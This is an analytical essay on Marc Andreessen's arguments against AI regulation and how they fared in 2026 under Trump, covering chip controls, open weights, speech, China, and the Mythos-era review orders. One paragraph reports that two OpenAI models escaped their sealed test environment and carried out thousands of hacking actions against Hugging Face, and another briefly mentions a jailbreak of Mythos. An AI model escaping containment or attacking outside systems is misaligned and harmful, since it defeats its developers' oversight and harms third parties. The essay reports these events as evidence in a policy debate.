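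Andreessen's fear that "linear algebra" could become a state secret was even less likely to come true, because millions of students around the world learn it from textbooks. A government could much more easily have restricted AI by controlling chips and the weights of new models, as the export rule of January 2025 tried to do. Controls on new weights could still have hurt the open-weight developers his firm invests in.

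### The clip returns in 2026

The story reached a much larger audience in March 2026, during a dispute between the Trump administration and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours and said it contained the same restrictions in another form.

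That weekend, the clip of Andreessen telling Weiss about the meetings spread again on X. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, responded "True" but gave no evidence from the meetings. He added that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. His post drew nearly 60 million views. MRC Free Speech America then reported as fact that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the plan, but didn't name any of them.

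Some of Biden's AI officials did join Anthropic, including Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI Safety Institute. But when Pirate Wires looked into what 35 former Biden AI policy staffers were doing, it found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined the AI industry. Neither Andreessen nor Horowitz has publicly said that Chhabra or Kelly was in the room in May 2024.

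## The argument against regulating AI, and how it has fared

Andreessen made most of his case against regulating AI in two long essays in 2023, so it doesn't depend on what officials told him in May 2024. He argued to Douthat that nobody can contain AI, that a government which controls it will end up controlling speech, and that rules protect big companies from start-ups. The essays contain his fullest statements of two other claims, that slowing down helps China and that technological growth is the main source of human welfare.

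### Mathematics, chips and weights

Andreessen told Douthat that open-source AI was "just math and code on the internet", repeating a point from his June 2023 a16z essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued there that governments can guard plutonium because it is scarce, but anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers. He wrote that stopping AI's spread might take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers", and that such oppression would leave no society worth protecting.

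He is right about the knowledge, and about models that developers have already published. But building a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in very large data centres. Governments can find and count these chips and data centres, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. Horowitz complained to AWG that regulators would be telling people "you can't do enough math". A limit on computing power does restrict how much mathematics developers can do, and officials can enforce it because the calculations require this hardware.

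Published weights are much harder to control, but that doesn't clearly support Andreessen's argument against regulation, because developers can't recall them and any safety check therefore has to come before release.

A better defence of his view is that developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computing power, so one that takes a giant data centre this year may need only a few machines later. Chip controls would then delay a dangerous capability but not prevent it. The delay is still useful if defenders use it, for example, to repair software before attackers have the same tools.

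### Speech

In his a16z essay, Andreessen accepts that every country bans some content and that any platform will have some restrictions. But he argues that once a system exists for removing even the worst material, officials and activists will demand that it remove more, a slippery slope he calls "an inevitability". He drew this lesson from social media and expects the stakes to be higher with AI, which he thinks will become "the control layer for everything in the world". He told The Free Press that political control of AI might be a million times more dangerous than political control of social media.

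Yet much AI safety regulation has little to do with opinions. A tester can check whether a model helps people write computer viruses without considering what it says about immigration. Andreessen blurs the difference partly by misunderstanding the term "AI alignment". He says it is used by people worried about harms such as hate speech. Researchers mostly use it to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and many of them work on it because they fear the extinction risk he dismisses elsewhere in the essay.

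Still, an official who can hold back a model on security grounds might use that power for other purposes, and some of the best evidence for Andreessen's worry about speech now comes from the administration he supported. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set a standard of ideological neutrality for models that agencies buy. When his White House began considering reviews of new models in 2026, critics feared that it would block those it considered "woke" or demand favours from their makers, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

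### Who gains from rules

Andreessen argues that regulation helps large companies, and he borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers" to explain why. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally. He casts sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and companies seeking protection from competitors as the bootleggers, and says the bootleggers win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 have since become much larger. His firm, a16z, repeats the argument in a later essay, "The Precautionary Empire", and gives it as the reason for its political programme.

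Lawmakers can, however, exempt small companies. Dodd-Frank reserved its strictest supervision for banks above a certain size, and Biden's AI order applied its main reporting rule only above a very high level of computing power. Such an exemption addresses much of the complaint about compliance costs. It does less for a start-up that builds on someone else's large open-weight model, because rules could stop the model's developer from publishing it.

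The story also fits a16z, an investor that profits from light regulation and works alongside people who sincerely believe in it. Andreessen writes that exposing motives isn't enough and that both groups' arguments deserve an answer on their merits, which is also true of his own arguments.

### The race with China

In the 2023 essay, Andreessen says the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it. He accuses the Communist Party of wanting AI for "authoritarian population control" and urges the West to build and adopt the technology as fast as it can. He calls this Ronald Reagan's strategy for winning the Cold War. Reagan built up American arms, but in 1987 he also signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles.

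This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can contain AI. If AI is "like air", as Andreessen writes, China will soon have whatever America invents, and publishing weights speeds up the transfer. He could reply that the rest of the world will build on somebody's open-weight models, and that these should be American. Fortune (2026) reported that open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI kept coming close to the best American models. Their progress supports his point that restrictions on American developers alone can't keep powerful models out of circulation.

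Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making advanced AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants an early pause in AI research, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. So even a strong advocate of slowing down accepts that America can't pause indefinitely if China races ahead. He disagrees with Andreessen mainly about how dangerous the race is and whether to seek a deal first.

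### Growth and the people outside the market

Andreessen's moral case rests on techno-optimism. In the manifesto, he names three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. He therefore argues that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

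Nordhaus's figure describes how innovators and everyone else share the gains from an invention. It doesn't measure the harm the invention may do to bystanders. Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change, favours a carbon tax because polluters otherwise don't pay for the damage they cause. Safety researchers reason about AI in much the same way. If a model helps someone spread a disease, or escapes its developer's control, many of the victims won't be the company's customers, so the company has too little reason to prevent the harm.

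Suppose a year's delay would lose benefits worth *B* and lower the probability of a catastrophe by *p*. If the catastrophe would do harm *L*, the delay is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. The two sides disagree about *p*. Andreessen counts lost lives in *B*, which is fair, but he treats *p* as practically zero for the danger that AI itself turns on people. He calls that fear "a profound category error" because AI isn't alive and wants nothing, and he asks believers for a testable hypothesis.

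An incident in July 2026 gave him part of an answer. Two of OpenAI's leading models escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Hugging Face found the models had carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The models didn't have to be alive to do this, and for those few days they weren't "controlled by people", as Andreessen had promised in his 2023 essay that AI would be. But the break-in was very far from an attempt to destroy humanity, and a defender of Andreessen could say that it called for better security at one company.

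Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would rely on existing criminal law and on AI as a defensive tool. The National Security Agency has similarly used Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, to search for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. But defenders benefit most if they get such a model before attackers do, which is a reason to delay its general release.

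### The objection from Trump's own side

Douthat interviewed Steve Bannon soon after Andreessen and contrasted the two men in a column that The Japan Times reprinted. He thought opposition to "wokeness" and the administrative state united Trump's coalition only on the surface. Andreessen saw the alliance as a chance to free Silicon Valley from regulation, while Bannon saw an unregulated Silicon Valley as another form of the globalism Trump had run against in 2016, and possibly as a step toward a "post-human future" in which machines make ordinary people obsolete.

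Better safety testing wouldn't satisfy Bannon, who partly fears that even a perfectly obedient AI could take people's work and give a small elite more power. Andreessen's answer, in the 2023 essay, is that automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on new things and so creates new jobs. Even if machines replaced all existing labour, he expects that prices would fall almost to zero and new industries would appear. Horowitz told AWG in 2026 that people with initiative could put armies of AI agents to work for them.

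They are right that past machines didn't cause lasting mass unemployment, but that history is a weaker guide to AI, which might do both the old jobs and the new ones. Cheap goods also wouldn't address the part of Bannon's complaint that concerns power and human dignity. Douthat had identified a weakness in the coalition. Platformer observed that by May 2026 public anger about data centres was setting the administration against its own base.

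### Trump's first year

At first Trump did what his supporters in tech had hoped. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and three days later he signed another that promised to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance made two points similar to those in Andreessen's essays. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush their competitors.

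Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, a16z, became a senior White House adviser on AI, and Andreessen himself joined the president's science council in March 2026. By then, he and Horowitz were major donors to the super PAC Leading the Future. The administration pushed for a ban on most state AI laws and pressured Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their bills.

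Some of Trump's other actions towards AI companies were highly interventionist. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to The Ringer (2026), Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI until the summer of 2025, considered the label close to a tyrannical attack on private property.

### The turn after Mythos

Mythos changed the administration's mind about testing. Anthropic had given roughly 50 companies a preview of the model and wanted to add about 70 more, but the White House objected on security grounds. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute under Biden.

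Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June asked for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. It ruled out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order, which the White House titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still opens by condemning the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers.

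Ten days later the government imposed export restrictions that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports that officials suspected a group linked to China of gaining access to Mythos 5. They also cited a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, that Amazon had found.

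Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Sacks replied that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The government lifted the restrictions in late June, after Anthropic added more cybersecurity safeguards.

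Next, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners. It released the model to the public on 9 July after what it called a green light from the government. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, reports that Altman welcomed government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

Officials presented the framework for these reviews to companies on 4 August but wouldn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. During a review, developers would have to limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public, but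 Mitchell learned that officials were considering whether to include them later.

### Did the bet pay off?

404 Media states its conclusion in the title of *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. A "decel" is someone who wants to slow AI down, in the slang of people who want it to advance as fast as possible. Mike Masnick makes a similar complaint, in effect accusing Andreessen and Horowitz of inconsistency for sticking by a president who, he says, went further than Biden on AI.

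On closed models, the record supports Masnick. Biden's order only required the largest developers to report to the government. Trump's government forced two models off the market and influenced when the public could use a third. A company that waits for approval is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, whatever the June order calls it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

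Andreessen's defenders can reply that Trump exempted open models, which matter most to many start-ups. Fortune reported that the exemption might help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, although it also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. But Biden's Commerce Department had also advised against restricting the open models of its day, so the exemption preserved a freedom that start-ups already had.

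They can also say that Trump's officials, unlike Biden's, acted on a danger they could see rather than a forecast. Mythos could exploit software flaws, and the July break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for testing. Waiting for evidence is a sensible principle for someone who thinks caution leads to deaths. It doesn't justify every measure, since Anthropic disputed the evidence behind the June restrictions. And because the government had no settled rules when the danger arrived, it resorted to export law and private negotiation. Andreessen had complained to Douthat that crypto regulators punished companies without defining the rules. Companies outside the August meetings could make a similar complaint, since Axios describes them as still uninformed about the framework.

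The outcome Andreessen said officials had described to him hasn't happened so far. More than two or three companies build frontier models, and start-ups can still publish their code. The tech right also kept enough influence to help delay and narrow the June order. It had access to the president, but he was still willing to stop a model's release.

### What Andreessen has said since

In public, Andreessen has kept to his earlier views. On 1 January 2026, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) re-released their 2023 podcast episode about the manifesto. According to an automated summary of his February appearance on The a16z Show, he blamed regulation for slower productivity growth since 1971 and described AI as a contest between America and China.

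Later in the year he gave an interview to *Beyond P(doom)*, a programme from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The title refers to the slang term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The programme's description presents AI's power to transform the world as settled, and lists as topics who will bear the costs, whether institutions can absorb the disruption, and what government and business must do to keep the losses "survivable". These questions are closer to Bannon's than to the manifesto's, but the programme's choice of topics isn't evidence that he has changed his mind.

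The demand for a slower pace has also spread inside the industry. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. In the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing frontier development but still rejected a complete pause. Andreessen does not appear to have replied publicly to either appeal. In his 2023 essay, he dismissed safety campaigners as a cult or as people paid to be "doomers", but that poorly describes employees who build the technology and may lose money if it slows. His theory of bootleggers fits Amodei better, since a large company could benefit from rules that hold back its rivals.
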